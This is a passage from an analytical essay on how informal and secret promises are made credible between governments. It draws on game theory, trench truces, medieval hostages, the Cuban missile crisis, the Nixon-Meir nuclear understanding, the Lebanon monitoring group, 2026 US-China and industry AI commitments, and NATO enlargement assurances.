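| 3 | Cooperates | Defects in reprisal |
| 4 | Defects in reprisal | Cooperates |

The reprisals continue until one side makes another mistake, which is as likely to leave both sides defecting as both cooperating. Each side believes that the other started it. Two exploiters alternate between 6 and 0, averaging 3 instead of 4. Two trustworthy parties alternate between 3 and 0, averaging 1.5, which is less than the 2 they would get from open hostility. The trustworthy parties therefore lose more from the misunderstanding, even though they have less reason to fight.

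### How much to forgive

Generous tit for tat always cooperates after cooperation, and sometimes after a defection too. Per Molander described the strategy in 1985, and the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund rediscovered it about five years later. The documentation of EGTtools, a software library for simulating such games, gives the probability with which it forgives a defection:

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

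Each term is the forgiveness rate, q, above which one kind of cheating beats steady cooperation. A player that cheats once and then returns to cooperating gains 2, and with probability 1 − q it loses 4 in the next round. It gains on average only if 4(1 − q) is less than 2, which means q is above one half. A player that always defects gets 6 when the other side forgives it and 2 when it does not. Its average, 6q + 2(1 − q), exceeds the 4 from steady cooperation only if q is above one half. Both terms are therefore one half here, and a generous player can forgive half of all defections on average. It has to do so unpredictably, because an exploiter that knew which defections the other side would forgive could cheat only then.

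At that rate of forgiveness, a single misreading leads on average to one reprisal instead of an endless series. But the formula assumes that players care about later rounds as much as the present one. If each round matters only 0.8 times as much as the one before, the highest safe rate of forgiveness falls to 0.375, and if it matters half as much, the rate falls to zero. A government should therefore forgive less when its rival's leader may soon leave office.

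In a simulation that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1992, many strategies competed while making occasional errors. Defectors did well at first, then strict players close to tit for tat displaced them, and finally a generous strategy that forgave about one defection in three took over. The formula also gives one third for the payoffs they used. Discover's *Forgiveness Math* stresses that the generous players could succeed only after harsher ones had removed the defectors. Axelrod likewise concluded that the right amount of forgiveness depends on the environment, and that generosity suits environments where endless recrimination is the main danger.

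Scientific American uses the term more loosely to describe Kennedy's policy in 1962 and 1963. He answered the missiles in Cuba with a blockade, and months later offered cooperation again. The description is reasonable because the Soviet Union had broken a promise to send Cuba only defensive weapons, so Kennedy had a breach to retaliate against and then forgive.

The same label fits Jordan's conduct in 1991 less well, because the danger was mutual fear and there had been no breach to forgive. Admirers of King Hussein's promise to Shamir have used it, and the best argument for it is that Shamir let Jordan's mobilisation pass when his generals wanted to answer it in kind. But a generous player forgives without finding out what happened, while Shamir asked what the mobilisation was for and acted on the answer. He had to decide whether Hussein was trustworthy enough, so the relevant parameter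 is the trust threshold, not a forgiveness rate.

The label fits the longer history between Jordan and Israel better, because Hussein kept meeting Israelis in secret even after the Samu raid and the loss of the West Bank in 1967.

### Quiet sectors on the Western Front

In the First World War, soldiers in opposing trenches often kept an unspoken bargain not to harm each other. Ashworth (1980), in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918*, reconstructed this "live and let live" system from diaries, letters and veterans' testimony. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* describes men walking about openly above the trenches. Germans fried sausages and the British fried bacon, although on an active front the smoke would have drawn fire. Some soldiers grew vegetables, kept cows for fresh milk or had pianos. The soldiers on these quiet fronts were not short of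 ammunition, so they were evidently choosing not to use it.

Trench warfare suited this kind of bargain because the same units faced each other for long periods and either could retaliate within minutes of a breach. In his chapter on the truces, Axelrod describes how German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, to show the British what they could do. He also describes a salvo that landed while men from both sides were out in the open. A German soldier shouted an apology and blamed the Prussian artillery, which gave the British a reason not to start a cycle of reprisals. The apology also suggests that the truce met Lipson's test for an implied promise, since a soldier who saw the quiet as mere habit would have had nothing to apologise for.

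The statistician Andrew Gelman has objected that this was not a prisoner's dilemma, because a soldier gained little by shooting and was safer under cover. The Institute for Advanced Study partly supports him, reporting that men returned fire when fired upon but otherwise preferred to leave the enemy alone. If Gelman is right, most soldiers were closer to trustworthy types than to exploiters. For most of them, the threat of retaliation would then have mattered less than the assurance that the other side also wanted quiet, though the threat could still restrain the occasional soldier who was eager to fight.

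The generals wanted the enemy to suffer losses. They examined casualty figures for signs of inactivity, and in the second half of the war they took more direct control, partly by ordering raids on particular trenches. Axelrod explains that raids worked where general orders to be aggressive had failed because soldiers could not fake them. Gunners could satisfy an order to shell the enemy by aiming to miss, but headquarters expected a raid to produce prisoners or, failing that, casualties. The raids killed men on the other side, and their comrades took revenge. The soldiers had kept their bargain with the enemy while they could choose whether to attack, but they did not have the authority to refuse an order to do so.

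### A reputation for honesty

Retaliation requires the same two parties to meet again. If other governments hear of a broken promise and stop trusting the state that broke it, their distrust can replace the victim's retaliation. The condition on d is then the same, but the next round may be with another state.

The political scientist Anne Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that a diplomat's word alone is often believed because a state caught bluffing loses its credibility for a while, and with it the ability to settle later disputes by talking. A state therefore has a reason to tell the truth even when a bluff might succeed, and to give way in disputes it cares little about so that others will believe it in those it cares about most. One of her cases is China's warning in October 1950 that it would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. The United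 States did not believe the warning, partly, Sartori argues, because China had not carried out its earlier threats to take Taiwan.

Her argument is one answer to Aumann, who considered a single exchange in which a false promise carried no penalty. But the distrust has to last long enough to deter cheating. In the worked example, an exploiter gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 in each later round in which nobody trusts it. If others forget after one round, the delayed loss is worth less than the gain at any d below 1. If they remember for two rounds, the losses offset the gain only when d is at least 0.62. Others also have to find out about the cheating, and they may not if the promise was secret.

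Some scholars doubt that governments pay much attention to each other's records. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined several crises, including those before the Second World War and those over Berlin and Cuba. He found that leaders judged an opponent's threats mainly by its current military power and the interests it had at stake. This evidence counts only indirectly against Sartori, because Press was asking whether a state would fight, and a government can have a record of backing down without ever having lied.

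If reputations do matter, the receiver of a promise needs to know whether they belong to the leader or the state. Studies of alliances support both answers. Douglas Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) tied records of honouring alliances to individual leaders, and found that leaders with a record of violations were less likely to form new alliances. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), by Mark Crescenzi and colleagues, used the past conduct of states, and found that governments preferred allies with a record of reliability. Both results can hold, because a leader who stays in power for decades makes most of the state's record.

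Experiments can separate a leader's reputation from the state's. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), by Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth, did this with surveys about hypothetical countries. Respondents attached a reputation to the leader or the state according to how much influence each had had over the decision. This seems sensible, though the respondents were members of the public, not officials with intelligence reports. It would mean that a dictator who breaks a promise mostly damages his own reputation, while breaking a promise that a legislature debated and approved damages the country's.

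Promises can be easier to enforce when a reputation belongs to the leader rather than the state. Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith argued in *Trust and Cooperation through Agent-Specific Punishments* (2000) that other states can refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated and resume once he is gone. This gives his citizens a reason to remove him, so although the prospect of an election shortens a leader's horizon, it can also make him more careful to keep his promises. This works only where citizens know what their leader did and can remove him.

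Hussein had been king since 1952, so Israelis who relied on Jordan's record were relying on his. That was convenient for Shamir, but it also meant the trust built over thirty years of secret talks might not extend to the next king.

### Collateral and medieval hostages

Parties who cannot count on future dealings can put something at risk now. If an exploiter hands over collateral worth F and loses it by cheating, it gets T − F from cheating a cooperator instead of T. The gain disappears when

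F ≥ T − R = 2

If the exploiter posts collateral of 3, it gets 3 from cheating a cooperator, the same as a trustworthy party would. The exploiter will then behave like a trustworthy party, provided that it gets the collateral back if both sides defect.

Handing over collateral also works as a costly signal, because only a party that keeps its promise gets the collateral back. But the holder must be honest too, because a holder that wants to keep the collateral may invent a breach. The ideal collateral is therefore precious to the giver and of little use to the holder, and a ruler's child comes close.

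Adam Kosto wrote the main history of medieval hostage-giving, *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012). Unlike modern hostages, medieval hostages were given by one party to the other as part of an agreement. Olsson's *Hostages of the Northmen*, which follows Kosto's definition, describes the hostage as a third party who gave up his liberty to guarantee somebody else's promise. Kosto reviewed 325 cases from the years 500 to 1000 alone. Often both sides gave hostages, usually to secure a temporary ceasefire, and took them back when it ended. It was less common for only one side to give hostages, and this mostly happened after a defeat.

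The crusaders who conquered Livonia and Prussia in the thirteenth century used one-sided hostage-taking. *The Lives of Hostages and Their Influence on the Conversion and Acculturation* (Kaljusaar, 2016) counts at least 40 occasions on which they demanded hostages, usually the young sons of local nobles and sometimes two or three dozen at once. In theory, the boys' lives guaranteed their fathers' obedience and new Christian faith.

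According to the publisher's summary of Kosto's book, parties often broke their agreements, but holders rarely executed hostages. Beach Combing (2012), in *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times*, a history blog post, reports that Kosto found only "about thirty cases from 1500" in which a hostage died this way, which probably means 30 of 1,500 cases, or 2 per cent. The risk after a breach also depends on how many of the promises were broken, and many must have been kept. If, purely for illustration, parties broke one agreement in three and every killing followed a breach, holders would have killed hostages after 6 per cent of breaches. The threat would then deter a father only if he valued his son at least about 17 times as much as what he gained by breaking his word.

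Many fathers presumably valued their sons that highly, but some gambled that the holder would be reluctant to harm the hostage. In 1152 John Marshal gave his son William to King Stephen of England as a hostage during a siege, then used the truce to strengthen his castle. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the "hammers and anvils" to make better sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William. Diarmait of Leinster took the same gamble with the king of Connacht and lost. The king warned him after his first rebellion and sent him his son's head after the second.

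The two kings may have acted differently partly because of their characters, but a king also has a practical reason to hesitate before killing a hostage, since he would lose his leverage over the father. According to Science Norway, King Olaf of Norway took the son of Sigurd, the earl of Orkney, to make Sigurd obey him. The boy died soon afterwards, and Sigurd considered himself free of Olaf's orders.

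Harm to the hostages could still serve as a warning to others. Bennett and Weikert (2016), in *The State of Play*, point out that holders also starved and mutilated hostages, so counts of executions understate the danger. Cnut, the Danish prince who later ruled England, disfigured hostages whom the English had given his father, and the survivors were a lasting reminder of the penalty for breaking an oath.

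Other hostages came to no harm even when their families went to war. Ecgfrith, the son of King Oswiu of Northumbria, was a hostage at the Mercian court in 655 when his father fought the Mercians and won. The chronicler Bede gives no hint that anybody hurt him, as Lavelle notes in *Perceiving and Personifying Status and Submission in Pre-Viking England*. Lavelle suggests Northumbria may have held Mercian hostages too, though Bede mentions none. He also argues that holding hostages raised a king's standing, and that early English hostages had more to fear from dishonour than from violence. King John of England similarly displayed two Scottish princesses at his court to show his power over their father. If rulers wanted hostages partly for prestige, the rarity of executions is weaker evidence of how well collateral secured promises.

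The side that gave hostages as collateral could also get them back by force. When the Estonians rebelled in 1222–23, they captured German knights and merchants and exchanged them for their own sons, who were being held as hostages. Accidents and private quarrels also endangered hostages. According to Kaljusaar, a man in Riga fatally stabbed a hostage from the Curonians, a people of western Latvia. He was avenging his brother, a monk the Curonians had killed in a raid three years earlier, before the agreement that the hostage was guaranteeing.

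Money has some advantages over a child hostage as collateral. Pity won't stop the holder from keeping it, and the holder can keep only part of it after a small breach. Software agents can also use deposits of money as collateral.

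## Secret promises, public promises and monitors

A broken promise damages a reputation only if people hear about it. King Hussein gave Shamir his word in secret, so hardly anyone outside the two governments would have known if he had broken it. Making a promise public solves this problem, but some leaders can make a promise only if very few people know about it.

### The price of backing down in public

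In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon argued that a government can convince a rival that its threats are serious through audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home when people see him back down. In his model, two governments in a crisis choose from moment to moment whether to attack, back down or hold out. Backing down does a leader more damage the longer the crisis lasts, so a leader who is bluffing does better to back down early, and one who holds out is probably serious. Fearon thought this helped democracies make believable threats, because their leaders answer to voters.

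The same reasoning applies to promises. Let A be the price a leader would pay at home for breaking a promise, and q the chance that the public finds out. An exploiter in the worked example then keeps its promise when

qA ≥ T − R = 2

If A is 5, the public must have at least a 40 per cent chance (q) of learning about the breach. Publishing the promise raises A, since voters cannot punish a leader for breaking a promise they never heard of, and a monitor raises q.

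Michael Tomz tested the idea on Americans in a survey experiment published in 2007. Respondents read about a president who stayed out while one country invaded another. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher if he had first threatened to intervene. Historical evidence is less favourable. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued that leaders mostly avoid threats clear enough to trap them, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent.

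An assurance to an enemy is a harder case than a threat. In a 2015 study by Jack Levy and colleagues, Americans penalised a president who promised to stay out of a war and then entered it, but less than one who backed down from a threat. Some audiences would even reward the breach. Many of Hussein's subjects sympathised with Saddam, and might have been angrier to learn that the king had made a promise to Israel than that he had broken it. For a leader in that position, A is negative, and publicity makes the promise less reliable.

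### How a secret can support a promise

Secrecy gives a leader room to concede. Lipson's account of informal agreements covers the advantages of discretion and of avoiding a ratification vote. Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) adds that a private threat may work better than a public one, because the other side can give way without humiliating itself and its leader incurs no audience costs for conceding.

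Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013) that a secret assurance can also be credible because it is secret. If a leader's supporters would hate the promise, the other side could hurt him by revealing it, so he would be foolish to make it unless he meant to keep it.

A secret that would hurt the promiser if published works like collateral, as long as the other side would publish it after a breach. But it is worse collateral than a hostage or a deposit, because the other side cannot give it back once the promise has been kept. The other side will probably stay silent even after a breach if publishing would hurt it as much as the promiser. It may also publish even though the promiser kept its word, if publishing would help it.

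### The missiles in Turkey

The best-documented secret promise of the Cold War concerned the Jupiters, American nuclear missiles that NATO had agreed to station in Turkey. Robert Kennedy discussed them with the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, on the night of 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, reported that he had asked about Turkey himself. According to the cable, Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty if this was the only obstacle to a settlement. Kennedy added that the United States would need four to five months to withdraw the missiles and that the president could not discuss this in public.

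Kennedy said the alliance had formally decided to put the missiles in Turkey, so a unilateral American decision to remove them would "seriously tear apart NATO". Congressional elections were ten days away, and according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the American side also feared that the public and the allies would see an open deal as a concession to blackmail.

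Kennedy told Dobrynin that only two or three people in Washington knew besides himself and his brother. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, later recalled that about eight advisers had agreed on the message. They kept it from the other members of the president's crisis committee, including Vice President Lyndon Johnson.

Khrushchev announced the next day that he would remove the missiles from Cuba. He then tried to get the Turkish part of the understanding in writing by describing it in a confidential letter to the president. Robert Kennedy handed the letter back on 30 October. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy confirmed the understanding but refused to exchange letters about it, however confidential, because nobody could know when such letters might surface. He said that if this one appeared, it could do "irreparable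 harm to my political career".

In place of the letter, Kennedy gave his word. He also named two people who knew about the understanding, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the Soviet specialist Llewellyn Thompson, and invited Dobrynin to ask them. Finally, he pointed to an earlier oral promise, to withdraw American soldiers from Thailand, which his brother had kept. That promise had followed a private Soviet appeal in June 1962, so Moscow could judge from its own experience whether it had been kept.

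The letter would have been stronger collateral than any of these, because the Soviet government could have used it to prove that there had been a deal if Washington denied it. Dobrynin took the letter back before he had instructions from Moscow, reasoning that refusing would only weaken Kennedy's statements. He seems to have thought it better to keep Kennedy willing than to hold a document that Kennedy resented.

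The Americans also had to keep Khrushchev from revealing the secret, which he had a reason to do even if they kept their word. He appeared to have retreated in exchange for little more than a promise not to invade Cuba, and news of the Jupiters would have made the bargain look fairer. Robert Kennedy's notes for the meeting, which his biographer Arthur Schlesinger later published, contain a warning that the deal was off if the Soviets published any document about it. Until the missiles left Turkey, each side could punish the other, Moscow by embarrassing the Kennedys and the Kennedys by leaving the missiles in place.

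The notes also state firmly that there was no quid pro quo, whereas Dobrynin's telegram reports that Kennedy confirmed an understanding. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls what the president offered a "hedged promise". The two sides could describe the same conversation differently because nobody had signed anything, which suited the Americans.

The United States quietly removed the missiles in the spring of 1963, as *Documents of the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes. The last one in Turkey came down on 24 April, about four weeks after the latest date Robert Kennedy had estimated. Fear of exposure may have helped keep the Americans to their promise, but they had little reason to cheat. The Jupiter missiles stood in the open, took a long time to fuel and would have been easy targets, and a submarine with Polaris missiles could replace them from the Mediterranean.

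The secrecy misled Congress and the public. Rusk and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told congressional committees early in 1963 that there had been no deal. Khrushchev's letter became public only about thirty years after the crisis. Until the participants began to talk, Americans could easily conclude that firmness alone had made Khrushchev give way, which was a poor guide to handling the next crisis.

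### Nixon, Meir and a promise of silence

In 1969 Richard Nixon and Golda Meir, by then Israel's prime minister, made a promise that was harder to trace. Israel had a nuclear device by 1967, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), but American officials did not conclude until 1968–69 that an Israeli bomb was imminent. In a July 1969 memorandum quoted in History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, warned him that Israelis were probably more likely than almost anyone else to use such weapons, because their survival was genuinely threatened.

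Senior officials wanted to press Israel to stop, and their strongest leverage was the delivery of F-4 Phantom jets. Nixon let them question Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, but would not hold back the aircraft. Burr and Cohen (2014) describe this as overriding a near consensus among his senior advisers. On 29 July, two of those officials asked Rabin what Israel meant by its pledge not to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the region, whether it would sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and what it intended to do about missiles. Rabin left these questions for Meir's visit.

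Nixon and Meir met on 26 September. No written record of their conversation is available and no single document describes the accord (The Washington Times, 2009), so historians infer it from later papers. Meir apparently promised that Israel would not test a weapon, declare that it had one or otherwise reveal it. In return, Washington would stop pressing Israel. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of the conversation, Israel had no intention of signing the treaty. The White House then ended the yearly American visits to the reactor at Dimona.

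Disclosure would have hurt both governments. Arab states might have sought their own bombs or a Soviet guarantee, and Israel would have faced the American pressure it had just escaped. Admitting an exception for a friend would have embarrassed the United States, which was asking other countries to renounce nuclear weapons. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) points out that ratification of the NPT was still uncertain at the time. The losses were more evenly balanced than in the Turkish case, where Khrushchev stood to gain from publicity, so neither side had much reason to talk.

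Silence was also a large part of Meir's promise, so if Israel had announced its bomb, it would have broken the promise publicly. This made the promise unusually easy to monitor. The United States lost little by ending its visits to Dimona, because Israel had restricted the last one so tightly that the inspectors could not make a full examination. By contrast, the whole world would hear a declaration and could probably detect a test. Detection was not perfect, however. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, and experts still dispute whether it was an Israeli nuclear test.

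The secrecy caused trouble inside the American government. The ambassador in Tel Aviv and the State Department's senior Middle East official tried and failed to get a record of the meeting. One of Kissinger's aides suggested telling the three or four people most responsible for carrying out the president's policy what the policy was. Kissinger wrote on the memorandum that he had never seen the record either. In mid-1970 a State Department official was still trying to schedule another visit to Dimona. These officials only wasted their time, but a promise of restraint could fail if the officers who had to carry it out did not know about it.

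By 1975 the State Department was declining to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb. Officials worried that a leaked statement would "have the effect of fact". The understanding survived even after Mordechai Vanunu, a technician from Dimona, gave photographs of the plant to *The Sunday Times* in 1986, because neither government confirmed his account.

Later Israeli leaders were less content with an unwritten promise. Adam Entous reported in *The New Yorker* in 2018 that Bill Clinton and the three presidents after him had each signed a secret letter, which Israelis took as an assurance that Washington would not press them to give up their weapons. Nixon's promise apparently did not bind his successors firmly enough, so Israel had to ask each new president again.

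### Two understandings in Lebanon

Neither of these promises covered soldiers who were shooting at each other. In the 1990s Israel occupied a strip of southern Lebanon, where Hezbollah, a Shia armed movement backed by Iran, fought its troops. Hezbollah fired Katyusha rockets into northern Israel, and Israel shelled Lebanese villages. In July 1993 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon for a week. Human Rights Watch counted about 120 Lebanese civilians killed and some 300,000 people displaced, while rockets killed two Israeli civilians.

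The American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, helped end the fighting by working through Syria, which had troops in Lebanon and influence over Hezbollah. The resulting understanding was oral. Hezbollah would not fire rockets into northern Israel, and Israel would not attack civilian targets in Lebanon. Both could still fight each other's forces inside Lebanon.

Each side considered itself bound only if the other kept its promise, and each decided for itself whether the other had. If an Israeli shell hit a house, Hezbollah could call it an attack on civilians, while Israel could say it had been aiming at a rocket crew. Hezbollah would fire a salvo in reply, and Israel would then retaliate. Tit for tat has the same weakness when one side misreads the other's move, though here civilians suffered the reprisals.

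The understanding failed in April 1996, and Israel launched a larger campaign. Human Rights Watch counted 154 civilians killed in Lebanon. More than a hundred of them died on 18 April, when Israeli shells hit a United Nations compound at Qana where villagers had taken shelter. Christopher negotiated again, in competition with the French foreign minister, and this time the talks produced a written text, which the governments published on 26 April but nobody signed.

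| | July 1993 | April 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Oral | Written and public, but unsigned |
| Lebanese side | No rockets into northern Israel | No attacks into Israel with any weapon |
| Israeli side | No attacks on civilian targets | No fire at civilians or civilian targets |
| Launching sites | No agreed rule | No attacks from populated areas or industrial and electrical sites |
| Who judged a breach | Each side for itself | Five-party monitoring group |
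| Time until the next major Israeli offensive | 32 months | None before Israel withdrew, 49 months later |

The 1996 text said that civilians should not be attacked under any circumstances, so a breach by one side no longer excused an attack on civilians by the other. It also preserved the right of self-defence, which left room for argument. Lebanon and Israel promised to ensure that the terms were kept, and Lebanon's promise covered "armed groups in Lebanon" without naming Hezbollah. This wording spared Israel from having to deal with Hezbollah and Hezbollah from having to recognise Israel.

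The monitoring group consisted of the United States, France, Syria, Lebanon and Israel. A government that alleged a violation had to complain within 24 hours. Delegates then met at Naqoura, on the Lebanese coast near the border, under an American or French chairman. They heard both accounts and tried to agree on a report. Every report had to be unanimous, so the accused government could block a finding against it. Even so, the group sometimes published reports that held one side responsible. If the delegates could not agree, the matter went to their foreign ministers.

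This procedure could not punish anyone, but it gave each side an alternative to firing back after an incident. It also put Israeli and Syrian officers in the same room, although their countries were formally at war. A government could tell an angry public that it had filed a complaint. It could also use the procedure to admit that a stray shell was a mistake, which in the earlier years it would have had to do by public statement or through a mediator.

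Civilians continued to die. In June 1999 rockets killed two people in the Israeli town of Kiryat Shmona, and Israeli aircraft bombed Lebanese power stations and bridges, killing about eight. Israel bombed power stations again in February 2000 after some of its soldiers were killed, and its delegation walked out of the monitoring group. Three months later Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon.

Still, there was no repeat of the 1993 and 1996 campaigns, each of which killed more than a hundred civilians. The monitors may deserve only part of the credit. Israel had learned from Qana how much a large bombardment could hurt it diplomatically, and Syria had its own reasons to restrain Hezbollah while it negotiated with Israel. The written understanding also differed from the oral one in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of monitoring.

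### Public promises about AI

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this promise in their accounts of the meeting. No outsider can check whether they keep it, because it concerns some of the most secret systems either state owns. In the terms used above, A may be large, but q is close to zero. The promise is plausible mainly because neither leader has an obvious reason to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. The temptation might grow if one side came to fear that an attack would leave it no time to decide.

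Donald Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but only orally. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Bessent first applied the promise to "any military decisions" and then, in the same interview, to "major" military operations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

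The difference matters because a rule about major operations would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small one. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention a military rule. The two leaders did publish a text on nuclear war the same day, a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that nobody can win one. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out that the declaration set no deadline or format for the talks it promised.

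The two governments did publish their promise of a communication channel for AI incidents, which they agreed on at the Washington summit in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which match closely apart from the name of the technology. The governments also promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The first had already taken place as part of the September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

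The channel is for cases in which one country might mistake an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would assure the other that AI agents had broken into the other's sensitive infrastructure without orders. A government that had ordered the break-in would also call it an accident, so a message over the channel is not credible unless the sender can attach evidence. The article also quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an incident and who will answer at each end.

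The American government might not have the evidence to send. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that China has broad authority over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis, much as Jordan and Israel were before 1991.

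On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen talks would cover how to test advanced models and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working or who would staff it.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a promise by companies rather than states. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page document with no legal force, which Trump called "morally binding". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and to keep an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works. An independent external auditor and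 a board committee are to provide further checks.

The companies have since accepted some dates. On 3 December they met administration officials and, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will introduce the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that day.

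A deadline makes it easier to hold someone to a public promise, because after 31 December a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor. It will be harder to learn what the auditor found. The accord does not require companies to report problems to regulators, as Lee and Hedlin note, and standards for the audits still have to be developed. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry group.

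In Lebanon, the monitoring group included both parties to the dispute and two outside powers, and the injured side could start an inquiry. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an outsider who suspects a breach has nowhere to file a complaint. The government could do some checking itself, but Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of its main testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British equivalent.

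Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported when the accord was signed that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. A separate federal task force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, just after the companies' last deadline.

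## How informal commitments break, and how often

A missed deadline is easy to recognise as a breach, but many informal commitments fail in less obvious ways, and the injured party cannot always identify anyone who cheated. The two sides may have understood the words differently, or the person who made the promise may have lacked the power to keep it.

### "One inch to the east"

In early 1990 the Soviet Union had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany. It also had a legal say in whether Germany could unite, as one of the four victors of the Second World War. The United States wanted a united Germany inside NATO, and on 9 February Secretary of State James Baker argued for this to Mikhail Gorbachev in the Kremlin.

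In the American record of the talk, the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1990), Baker says that if American forces stayed in a Germany that belonged to NATO, the alliance's jurisdiction would not move "one inch to the east". The Soviet record, available as the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and James Baker* (1990), has almost the same sentence.

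Baker then asked whether Gorbachev would prefer a united Germany outside NATO with no American troops, or one tied to NATO with an assurance that the alliance would not move east. In the Soviet record, Gorbachev said any broadening of the NATO zone was unacceptable, and Baker answered, "We agree with that." The American record, which the State Department released with passages removed, does not show this exchange. In both records, Gorbachev put off a decision. Baker said he did not yet have the Germans' agreement and that somebody might find a better approach.

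The next day Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, told Gorbachev that NATO would not extend to East German territory. Gorbachev told Kohl that the Germans could decide for themselves whether to unite. This was a large concession, and Gorbachev had only spoken assurances in return.

Baker's sentence left "east" undefined. It could mean East Germany, or everything between there and the Soviet border. He did not say how long the assurance would last, or whether he could give it on behalf of NATO's fifteen other members. American officials soon noticed that Germany could hardly belong to an alliance whose jurisdiction covered only part of the country. They dropped Baker's wording and spoke instead of a special military status for East Germany.

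The treaty on German unification, signed in Moscow on 12 September 1990, limited which forces could move into East Germany but did not cover new NATO members. Just Security's *A NATO Promise Not to Enlarge?*, whose author was in Baker's delegation, summarises the relevant article. Until the Soviet troops left, the only Western forces that could move in were German territorial units outside NATO's command. After that, German units assigned to NATO could enter, but foreign forces could not. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and Russian leaders have complained of a broken promise ever since.

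Kramer (2009), in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia*, argues that there was no promise to break, because the question of NATO taking in other Warsaw Pact states "never came up". When Gorbachev discussed Germany with his advisers for four hours on 26 January, he expected the Pact to survive, and nobody mentioned that its members might want to leave it for NATO. The first East European official to suggest closer ties with NATO was Hungary's foreign minister, on 20 February, eleven days after Baker's visit. On this reading, Gorbachev could not have asked for an assurance about Poland because he had not realised he might need one.

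This is good evidence about Gorbachev's thinking, but at least one Western minister was already thinking about NATO expanding into Eastern Europe. According to a British record of 6 February, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, West Germany's foreign minister, told his British counterpart that the Russians needed some assurance that Poland would not leave the Warsaw Pact one day and join NATO the next. Baker had taken the idea of limiting NATO's jurisdiction from Genscher. But Genscher was talking to an ally, so the record does not show that anyone told Moscow the same.

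Shifrinson (2016), in *Deal or No Deal*, agrees that the two sides never struck a formal deal, but argues that this is the wrong test because diplomats routinely rely on informal assurances. In American archives he found that officials repeatedly indicated, from spring to autumn 1990, that NATO would stay where it was and that Europe's new security arrangements would include the Soviet Union, while they kept open the option of expanding NATO. He concludes that enlargement violated the "spirit" of the negotiations, though he admits it is unclear whether Soviet leaders believed what they heard. Savranskaya and Blanton (2017), in *NATO Expansion*, also describe "a cascade of assurances about Soviet security". Kramer's reply to Shifrinson, in *Correspondence* (Kramer and Shifrinson 2017), did not settle the matter.

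Both camps can quote Gorbachev. In 2014 he told an interviewer that nobody had discussed NATO expansion in those years, as Just Security points out. But in the same interview he called the expansion a violation of the spirit of the assurances he had received in 1990.

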